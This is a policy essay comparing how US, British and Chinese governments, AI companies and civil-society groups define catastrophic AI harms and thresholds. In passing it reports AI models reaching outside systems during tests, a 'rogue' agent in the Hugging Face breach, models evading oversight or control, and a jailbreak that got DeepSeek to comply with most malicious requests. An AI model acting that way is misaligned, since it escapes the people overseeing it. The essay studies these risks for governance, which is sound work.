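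Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's 15 days, but gave up the requirement to publish safety plans before releasing a model. Maximum fines fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that they align key definitions with California's but other provisions differ markedly. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make detailed rules, so it may be able to update some requirements without a new act.

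Her complaint about specificity was a reason to clarify the definition, but it doesn't explain why the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models had to be removed, since a ban can also use a precise definition.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reviewed the 37-page draft, which was last edited on 29 September and never names Anthropic. One of its provisional titles is the AEGIS Act. The findings section, where a bill usually explains why it is needed, is blank. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, confirmed that the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices.

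Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court in Washington to suspend a model for an initial 45 days. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk must be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

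California law uses these figures to define what developers must plan for, while Anthropic's draft bill uses them to define when the government may intervene. Officials could not use the bill to block a model they expected to cause an attack that would kill 40 people and do $900 million in damage. They also could not use it against a model that might kill thousands two years from now, because the danger would not be imminent.

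In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Cimino defended the figures as "pulled directly from existing standards in California law". He added that the threshold would not remove companies' liability or the government's other powers, and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the threshold. Mowshowitz replied that the thresholds had always been a compromise between people who feared AI and an industry that wanted them higher, and that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach had strengthened the case for lowering them.

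California's figures are a poor justification for Anthropic's because legislators chose them for a disclosure law that, by Anthropic's account, mostly formalised what companies already did. A figure that works for deciding what goes into a safety plan may be much too high as a threshold for using an emergency power.

The October draft is also narrower than what Anthropic proposed in June. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, and Quartz (2026) listed AI that accelerates AI development among the four risks the framework covered. The draft does not make that risk a ground for blocking a model, though Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, credited the draft with other provisions on automated research.

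Hashim's main objection was that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or independent evaluators, and it would have to consider how an order might hurt the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. That is a fair reason to involve a court, but a court could guard against abuse while weighing both the harm of halting a model and the harm of leaving it in use.

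Anthropic's draft would also override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including those in SB 53 and RAISE. A rival U.S. House bill, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would override many of the same rules. It would license evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. An earlier House draft from June 2026 largely copied the states' definition of catastrophic risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

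After the criticism, Anthropic promised to reword the text on state laws to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. It made no firm promise to change the thresholds. Under the leaked text, the Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have to pass another law if 50 deaths turned out to be the wrong figure.

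## National government lists in the United States, Britain and China

California's legislators would have to pass a new act to change their definition of catastrophic risk, but national governments have changed their lists more easily. Between 2023 and 2026, US and British officials dropped bias from the harms their main AI programmes cover and made security the priority, without a vote in either legislature. China's government has a longer list, which includes both AI that escapes human control and content that threatens the political order.

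### NIST's twelve risks

The broadest American list comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department that writes voluntary technical guidance. President Joe Biden asked for guidance on generative AI in an executive order of October 2023. NIST published its *Generative AI Profile* in July 2024, after consulting a public working group of more than 2,500 people and inviting comments on a draft. It names twelve risks:

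- help with CBRN weapons
- "confabulation", meaning false statements that a model presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- leaks of private data
- environmental damage
- harmful bias, and outputs that become too uniform
- people trusting a model too much or growing attached to it
- disinformation and the loss of trust in information
- hacking, both with a model's help and against the model
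- violations of intellectual property
- obscene or abusive content, including child sexual abuse material
- faults that enter through other companies' data and components

NIST listed a risk only if generative AI created it or made it worse and there was already some empirical evidence for it. The evidence test ruled out what NIST called "speculative risks" from more advanced systems, so loss of control isn't among its twelve risks. A harm did not have to be severe. NIST's evidence test therefore admits most everyday harms and excludes unprecedented disasters, which is roughly the reverse of OpenAI's severity test. NIST was not very strict about evidence, though. It listed biological weapons while citing research in which chatbots had helped little more than a search engine.

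Biden's order also contained a much shorter list. It required developers to report on "dual-use" models, which it described in terms of three dangers: helping non-experts make CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. California's law later included three very similar dangers. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty but left NIST's profile available as voluntary guidance.

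### Security first in Washington

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, the general guide that the profile supplements, to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". If NIST applied the same instruction to the profile, it would have to remove or rewrite much of the material on disinformation, bias and environmental damage.

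The plan presented this as a way to protect free speech. That concern is serious for misinformation, because an agency that decides what is false can pressure developers over what their models tell people. But free speech has no bearing on how much electricity a model uses, and little on software that rejects qualified job applicants. The plan also offered no evidence that any of these harms was smaller than NIST had thought.

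In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that tested AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The renamed center was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to look for security flaws and foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems. The Action Plan added nuclear, radiological and explosive weapons to the list of risks.

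CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025, reflects these priorities. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also checked the models for misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as the American ones.

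Misleading political content therefore still counted as a harm if it came from a Chinese model, two months after the White House had told NIST to stop referring to misinformation. Foreign government propaganda is a security problem in a way that ordinary falsehoods aren't, but counting only foreign propaganda as a harm doesn't protect Americans from political manipulation by the American models most of them use.

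### The June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Until June 2026, these lists mainly affected what officials studied and recommended. That month, an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, proposed a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the outcome as a de facto licensing system. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

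It is hard to find out what standard of danger the government applied. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Without stated criteria, a developer can't tell whether officials will stop its next model because of its hacking skills, its knowledge of biology or something else. The public also can't tell whether Anthropic's models were any safer when they came back 19 days later.

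Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners for reasons of national security and foreign policy, so they suit a model that might help a hostile state build weapons. They are poorly suited to dangers from an American user or from the model itself, and they don't fit discrimination at all. They are also unusually hard to contest. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department act without the public notice and comment that most federal rules require, and it closes the usual route for challenging an agency's decision in court, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim.

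This episode makes Anthropic's draft federal bill look somewhat better. Whatever its other faults, it would have required the Commerce Department to name the danger and defend its reasoning before a judge.

The voluntary testing framework could have supplied the missing criteria. In early August, officials were about to discuss it with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). The White House finalised the framework that month but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner listed basic questions still open, including which models the framework covered and who had access to it. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

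Officials have good reason to keep some details secret, since an attacker could learn from precise weapons test results which capabilities to look for. But publishing the names of the harms, and roughly how much harm is too much, would give away very little. Britain already publishes similar information about other dangers in its National Risk Register.

### The White House accord

The White House was more open about a document it negotiated with the companies. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, not a reference to machines far more intelligent than people.

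The accord is two pages long and calls for four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also make sure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
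3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives the reports.

CAISI had already taken on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats in June 2025, but the clause on unintended hacking is new. Mascellino connects it with recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during tests. The companies had begun to report these incidents only that summer, so a harm can get onto a government's list within months if it causes a visible, embarrassing event that engineers know how to describe. A biased hiring model might do more damage over a year without causing such an event.

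Like Anthropic's outside reviewers, the auditor wouldn't have to ask whether the controls cover the right harms.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements but leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so the companies will work out most of the detail.

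### A proposal for federal hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) would have US federal agencies, rather than companies, set hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards at each level. The proposal, which names no author and is hosted by The Washington Sun, objects that "companies are deciding for themselves which models are dangerous". NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would write the scale together, test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

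The proposal borrows from two existing systems. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, largely by how much radioactive material they hold and how far the damage from an accident could spread. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses four biosafety levels for laboratories, based on how dangerous a microbe is and what staff do with it. In both systems, officials decide how dangerous something is before they decide what protection it needs, and an operator can't choose a lower category just because a competitor has.

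The comparison is weaker on measurement. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but they have to infer an AI model's danger from tests, and the model may do better once users give it new tools. In June, commenting on another plan for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, pointed out that the necessary evaluation methods, including metrics for loss of control and for AI that improves itself, didn't exist yet and would take several years to create. A six-month deadline would probably produce a rough first scale, which could still be useful if the agencies revised it often.

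The agencies would choose the scale's levels but not its subjects, because the proposal already limits it to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The proposal also restricts the federal examiners who would work inside AI companies to national security and explicitly keeps them out of content moderation. None of the agencies it names specialises in civil rights, employment or elections. The agencies' scale would therefore be more independent of the companies than current frameworks are, but not much broader.

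The proposal goes further than most lists in one respect. It would require AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions to undergo documented risk assessments and independent testing, much as new weapons do. Contractors who knowingly concealed serious risks could be liable for the harm. California's law, by contrast, excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. However, the proposal covers military AI that fails or proves unsafe, not AI that works as intended in an operation that harms civilians.

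### Britain's institute changes its name

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. The government gave it four areas to evaluate: abilities that people could misuse, such as helping with weapons or hacking; effects on society; the safety and security of AI systems; and loss of control. The effects on society included privacy, manipulation, damage to democratic institutions, biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

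On 14 February 2025, at a security conference in Munich, the technology secretary Peter Kyle announced that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, as Professional Security reported. According to the government's press release, the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

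Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with dropping bias, part of its original remit. But manipulation is still a subject of government research in Britain, despite the institute's new name. Later in 2025, researchers from the institute and several universities published experiments on political persuasion with 19 AI models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

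One argument for this division of labour is that testing a model for help with biological weapons requires security clearances and rare skills, while Britain already has regulators for equality and data protection. But the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found in September that the law in this area was "patchy and confused" and that no single body coordinated AI regulation. The committee, drawn from both houses of Parliament, heard about AI that produced sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and flagged workers for discipline without reasonable cause. It concluded that the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth, while taking important steps on some risks, especially those to national security.

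The committee's examples would all fit the British government's general definition of AI safety, which is preventing and mitigating accidental or deliberate harms from AI. That definition is too broad to settle which risks should get the government's money and attention. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, notes that people still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are.

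### No agreed threshold in Britain

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules for AI safety. The first is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds", meaning that the government had never decided how much harm from AI is too much. The committee thinks the government should set these definitions and thresholds and answer to Parliament for them.

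Several of the other gaps concern legal powers. Britain has no law specifically for frontier AI, and the AI Security Institute is not a regulator. It relies on companies' permission to test models, so it has no guarantee that it will see a new model before release, that it will hear about incidents, or that anyone will act if its assessment differs from the developer's. The committee also found no mandatory incident reporting, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, no power to halt a model's deployment, and too little protection for whistleblowers.

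Most of these powers would be hard to use without the missing definitions. Officials need to know what would justify halting a model, and companies need to know which incidents they must report. The American government stopped two models in June without publishing a standard. Britain has a respected testing institute but neither a standard nor the power to enforce one.

The committee names misuse, loss of control and cyberattacks as concerns, and quotes warnings from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, about rogue actors' interest in biological weapons. It also worries about "open-weight" models, many of them from China, which anyone can download and which are hard to control after release. Beyond these security risks, it calls for a digital rights framework with protections and remedies for people whom AI harms, and for a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Such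 a duty could cover harms that nobody had thought to list, although courts or regulators would still have to decide how much prevention is enough.

Twelve days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham made loss of control the government's most prominent concern. He told senior MPs about a letter from the AI Security Institute, which had warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute said it believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

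Burnham linked the warning to existing security problems, saying that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. His government has promised another £500 million for AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails that Burnham wants other countries to accept. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The last is that AI should be a force for good and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

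These principles would address some of the committee's complaints about reporting and verification, but they don't specify how much harm is acceptable. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and these may provide more detail. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

The British government has changed its emphasis twice in less than two years. In 2025 it focused most on people who misuse AI, and by late 2026 on systems that people might not be able to control. The second change is easier to defend than one that follows a shift in political mood, because it followed a warning from the government's own experts. But a list that depends on the prime minister's priorities could change just as quickly under the next prime minister.

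### China's framework and binding rules

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* covers more kinds of harm than the US and British security lists. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, led the drafting with AI institutes, research bodies and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. They released it on 15 September 2025, a year after the first edition.

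The drafters sorted risks into three groups. Some come from the technology itself, such as bias, unreliable answers and models whose reasoning nobody can explain. Others come from how people use AI, including cyberattacks, illegal content and help with nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The third group, which the first edition did not list separately, covers wider effects on society, such as lost jobs, strain on resources and people's dependence on humanlike chatbots.

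The 2024 edition of the framework also warned about AI that might copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The 2025 edition made preventing loss of control a guiding principle and proposed grading risks by how intelligent a system is, where people use it and how widely. Because wide use can raise a risk's grade, a diffuse harm is more likely to rank high than under OpenAI's definition.

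The framework is guidance, however, and companies must pay closer attention to binding rules. In 2023, the CAC and six other agencies issued interim measures for public generative AI services. These forbid content that incites subversion of the state, damages the country's image or undermines "national unity and social stability", along with terrorist propaganda, discrimination and harmful false information. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

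A technical standard sets out tests for these bans. It lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". A company must test its model with at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it isn't supposed to answer. OpenAI leaves out harms it can't measure, but China's regulators have developed detailed ways to measure political speech, which many Western developers would consider too vague to test.

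A 90% pass rate shows only that a model follows the rules, not that the forbidden answers would have hurt anyone. "Social stability" can refer to preventing ethnic violence or a panic, but officials can also use it to justify suppressing criticism of the Communist Party. China's rules probably best illustrate the danger that the White House saw in letting officials define misinformation. They also show that a longer list of harms doesn't necessarily protect the public better, because some entries may protect the government instead.

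Later Chinese rules have extended this approach. Under rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents that took effect on 1 November 2025, an incident can reach the top grade if it causes direct losses of more than 100 million yuan (about $14 million), or if a hack spreads illegal content that gets over a million views. These rules cover computer networks in general, not just AI, but they set a numerical threshold for political harm, which the American and British lists do not. In December 2025 the CAC also published draft rules on humanlike chatbots, covering emotional dependence and users at risk of suicide.

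People in China can influence some of these decisions. In April 2023, the CAC asked for public comments on its draft measures for generative AI. The final version exempted research and other services that companies don't offer to the public, and softened a requirement that training data be accurate. Businesses and scholars could therefore argue that a rule was impractical, but it would have been much riskier to argue that criticism of the government isn't a harm.

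### What each government counts

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Harm | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Partly, through the accord's clauses on model behaviour and unintended hacking | Yes | Yes |
| Discrimination | In NIST's 2024 profile, but not a CAISI priority | Not a focus of the AI Security Institute | Yes |
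| Misleading political content | CAISI tests Chinese models for it | The AI Security Institute studies persuasion | Yes, along with content that threatens the state |
| Minimum amount of harm | None published | None for AI | None in the framework, but figures for cybersecurity incidents |

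## Lists drawn up by civil-society groups

Charities, campaign groups and university researchers can't fine a developer or block a release, so their lists of harms matter only if these groups persuade someone who can. The groups don't agree on a list, as some focus on disasters that could kill millions of people or leave nobody in control of AI, while others focus on what AI already does to people's jobs, benefits and privacy.

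### Extreme risks and present harms

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, is best known for a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. That year the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, and two colleagues published a fuller list, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which sorts the dangers by cause: deliberate misuse, races between companies or armies, accidents in careless organisations, and AI systems that escape control. No AI system had yet caused a catastrophe on that scale, so they argued from hypothetical scenarios, experiments on models, and earlier disasters such as Chernobyl.

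The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. Its staff choose the indicators and collect the evidence before a panel of outside experts gives the marks, so the institute largely decides what companies are graded on. The December 2025 edition covered eight developers and 35 indicators in six areas, including current harms and "existential safety", which concerns plans for controlling AI far more capable than people. Anthropic and OpenAI did best overall, with a C+ each, but no company got more than a D for existential safety.

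Amnesty International starts from harms that have already happened. *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examined software that the Dutch tax authority used to detect childcare benefit fraud. The software treated foreign nationality as a risk factor, and in the wider scandal officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents. In 2022, Amnesty concluded that Facebook's algorithms had amplified hatred of the Rohingya before Myanmar's army drove them out in 2017, killing thousands. Although the army did the killing and a program that ranks posts isn't a frontier model, the case shows that "present harms" can be as large as the disasters in company frameworks.

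Access Now, which defends people's rights online, and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of European groups, focus more on what the law should forbid. In 2021 they and Amnesty helped draft an open letter calling for a global ban on facial recognition and similar tools that enable mass surveillance. EDRi also asked the EU to limit predictive policing, AI at borders, and software that decides who gets welfare. The AI Now Institute in New York directs its criticism at technology companies. Its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, treats the concentration of wealth and control in a few firms as a cause of many other harms, such as worse jobs.

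| Group | Main evidence | Who writes the list | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Scenarios, experiments, past disasters | Its researchers | Philanthropists, including Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) |
| Future of Life Institute | Company documents, public tests, questionnaires | Staff, with outside experts as graders | A very large cryptocurrency gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum |
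| AI Now | Studies of markets, policy and workplaces | Its researchers | Foundations |
| Amnesty International | Investigations of particular cases | Its researchers | Members and individual donors |
| Access Now | Reports from people at risk and partner groups | Staff, often in coalitions | Foundations, governments such as Sweden's, some companies |
| EDRi | Legal analysis and members' cases | Staff and member groups | Mostly foundations |

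Investigations can't document disasters that haven't happened yet, and imagining scenarios such as an engineered pandemic won't uncover harms that have already occurred, such as parents being wrongly accused.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations in September 2025, and it has brought people from both camps together. It calls for governments to agree on international prohibitions, with ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026. According to Euronews, the signatories warned that a patchwork of national and EU rules would not be enough for a technology that crosses borders, and wanted an independent body to oversee the new rules.

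A red line is stricter than a capability threshold because it forbids something under all circumstances, even if a developer adds safeguards. The campaign gives ten examples, six about how people use AI and four about what AI systems do. The table compares them with the main frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind.

| Proposed prohibition | Closest match in the four company frameworks |
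|---|---|
| **Uses** | |
| AI control over nuclear launches | None |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Meta studies AI-run machinery, such as drone swarms |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | None |
| AI that passes itself off as human | None |
| Child sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation of children | None |
| Superhuman persuasion used to manipulate large populations | Google DeepMind covers harmful manipulation |
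| **Behaviours** | |
| Uncontrolled release of AI that can attack critical infrastructure | All but Anthropic have a cyber threshold |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | All four, though only Google DeepMind has a nuclear threshold |
| Self-copying or major self-improvement without permission | All four cover AI that speeds up AI research |
| AI that people can't shut down after losing control of it | Meta and Google DeepMind cover models that evade oversight, and Anthropic covers sabotage |

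Most of the prohibited behaviours have a counterpart in the frameworks, but few of the prohibited uses do. One reason is that frameworks deal with what a developer's own model can do, whereas governments decide whether to put AI in charge of nuclear missiles or use it to watch a population. The example on children also covers a diffuse harm, and it calls for continuous monitoring on the grounds that such harms are "cumulative and may not be immediately visible".

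The campaign doesn't endorse any of its ten examples and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Signatories therefore support the idea of red lines without committing to a particular one, which helps explain why such different people signed. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* noted that some worked for AI companies. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations have now signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Hendrycks, who also advises xAI; Kate Crawford, a co-founder of AI Now; and Mary Robinson, a former UN human rights chief. Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu, signed as an organisation.

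AI Now, Amnesty, Access Now and EDRi are not among the signatory organisations. Many of the organisations that signed the list work on AI safety, although Nigeria's Paradigm Initiative and several other digital rights groups also signed. The campaign's individual signatories span AI safety and digital rights more convincingly than its organisations do. Its website names the organisers but not the funders.

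Within about six months of the launch, the organisers had held six workshops in five countries and met diplomats from more than twenty. They report that the same six subjects came up "independently" at every workshop: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The same campaign convened all the workshops, which weakens this as evidence of agreement. Mass surveillance, one of the ten examples, is missing from the six. So are mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations, which the text of the call names as dangers.

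The organisers describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". Using this as the test for inclusion makes harms that governments cause less likely to be listed. Few governments want a treaty that restricts their own police, however much damage surveillance does. This may be why surveillance is missing from the six subjects, but the campaign hasn't explained the omission.

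The campaign is likely to miss its deadline. By mid-2026 it could cite meetings, statements of support and a UNESCO working group, but there was no treaty and negotiations on one had not begun. According to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at a G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, which would be almost a year after the deadline.

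### A list from Latin America

Researchers in Latin America have drawn up a very different list from studying how governments there use AI. In *Oppressive A.I.* (2021), Joana Varon of the Brazilian organisation Coding Rights and the Chilean researcher Paz Peña named seven patterns:

- surveillance of the poor, who have to hand over data to get public services
- racism built into data and categories
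- designs that assume traditional gender roles
- "colonial extractivism", in which companies take data and natural resources from the region and profit elsewhere
- automation of policies that ration welfare
- insecure, badly paid work behind AI systems
- lack of transparency

One of their cases comes from Salta, in northern Argentina. In 2018 the province's governor said that software developed with Microsoft could identify, years in advance, girls who were 86% "predestined" to become pregnant as teenagers. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found that the developers had tested the software on data that overlapped with its training data, which made it look more accurate than it was. Varon and Peña would have objected even if the testing had been sound, because the system collected intimate data about poor girls and treated pregnancy as something to predict, when the province could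 have improved sex education.

Nobody died in Salta, and the project would not reach any of the numerical severity thresholds in company frameworks or American law. It also doesn't closely match any of the ten Red Lines examples, since a welfare office that scores girls for pregnancy risk could say it isn't running a general social scoring system. AI Now shares the concern about badly paid work. But the extreme-risk groups' lists largely omit the idea that a region can lose data, minerals and control over its public services to foreign companies.

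Varon and Peña chose cases that illustrated their argument, so their work doesn't establish how common these patterns are. Coding Rights, like AI Now, has received money from the Ford Foundation.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Counting what many lists mention can show whether a particular list is unusual. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) does this for published classifications of AI risk. In April 2024 the researchers searched academic databases and preprint servers for documents that proposed a classification, then followed citations and asked experts what they had missed, which produced 43 documents. They copied each risk into a database with a quotation and page number, and sorted the risks by adapting two existing schemes, one of them by Google DeepMind researchers. The resulting list has seven domains, divided into 24 narrower risks. One of the ten authors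 works for the Future of Life Institute.

The team has kept adding documents, including nine in December 2025 (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025). The database now holds more than 1,700 risks from 74 documents (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*). The shares below come from the March 2025 version, which had 65 documents.

| Domain | Share of documents | Most often mentioned risk in the domain |
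|---|---|---|
| Society, economy and environment | 76% | Concentrated power, and inequality or worse jobs (41% each) |
| Safety failures and limits of AI systems | 75% | Unreliable systems (56%) |
| Malicious use | 71% | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (57%) |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 70% | Unfair discrimination (63%) |
| Privacy and security | 68% | Loss of privacy (59%) |
| Relations between people and AI | 49% | Loss of human agency (33%) |
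| Misinformation | 46% | False or misleading information (37%) |

The nine newer documents can't have changed these figures much. Two of the original 65 contained nothing that fitted the categories, so the 63% for discrimination is 40 of 63 documents. If all nine newer documents mention discrimination, its share is now 68%, and if none do, it is 56%.

Slightly more documents mention discrimination than mention cyberattacks and weapons, so it is hard to dismiss as a fringe concern. There is also little agreement on which risks to include. The average document covers only 8 of the 24 risks, and none covers more than 19.

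The number of documents that mention a risk doesn't show how dangerous it is. A document with one sentence on discrimination counts as much as one with fifty pages on it, and an idea can spread because researchers copy each other's categories. Only 3% of documents mention the welfare of AI systems and 5% mention risks from many AI systems interacting, which may mean that these subjects are unimportant or just that they are new. The MIT AI Risk Initiative runs a separate survey of experts to find out which risks are worst.

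The totals also depend on how the researchers drew the categories. The 75% for safety failures doesn't measure concern about loss of control, because that domain also includes ordinary unreliable software. The narrower risk of AI pursuing its own goals appears in 48% of documents. Cyberattacks and weapons share a single category, so the published table doesn't show how many documents mention biological weapons.

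Slattery and colleagues left out of the AI Risk Repository any document that wasn't in English or that covered only one place, industry or type of risk. These rules are reasonable for a study of general classifications, and the researchers lacked the resources for translation. But they exclude much of what rights groups publish. They would rule out Amnesty's report on Dutch benefits because it covers one country, and could rule out a report on facial recognition because it covers one type of technology. A Brazilian list in Portuguese would be excluded for its language alone. Readers therefore can't use the repository to learn what civil society as a whole worries about.

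The same categories can help compare what researchers discuss with what governments regulate. In April 2026 the MIT team and CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, extended their mapping to over 1,000 governance documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

### Do categories reflect their authors' purposes?

*Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) argues that no list of AI risks is neutral, because institutions build them for particular purposes and have incentives of their own. A company's list helps its staff set priorities and satisfy regulators, but it can also influence which risks everyone else takes seriously. If a list treats danger as a property of the model, tests and safeguards become the obvious remedies, and the company's engineers the obvious people to take charge. Accountability and the rights of people who have been harmed then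 get less attention.

They use the Hugging Face breach as an example. News reports described a "rogue" agent and "out-of-control AI". An independent investigation detailed several human decisions that had contributed to the breach, even though governance was outside its scope. OpenAI also acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed an agent from the experiment reaching the internet in May. The same event can be classified as loss of control or as poor supervision, and the choice affects whether people ask for a better model or better management.

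The argument fits several civil-society lists well. EDRi wanted to change a law, so it listed uses of AI that a law could ban. The Red Lines organisers want a treaty, and they now emphasise subjects on which they think states could agree. Amnesty exists to expose violations of human rights, and its method favours harms with identifiable victims. Purpose therefore shapes rights groups' lists too, and it would also shape a list that followed Domino and Weedon's own preference for a human rights approach.

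A group's purpose only partly explains which harms it lists. The Center for AI Safety focuses on extreme risk, but its list includes accidents in careless organisations as well as dangers from the model itself. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on current harms as well as existential safety. Groups with different aims also overlap more than purpose alone would predict. The Center for AI Safety and AI Now both worry about concentration of power, although the first is more concerned about permanent tyranny and the second about corporate control of the economy.

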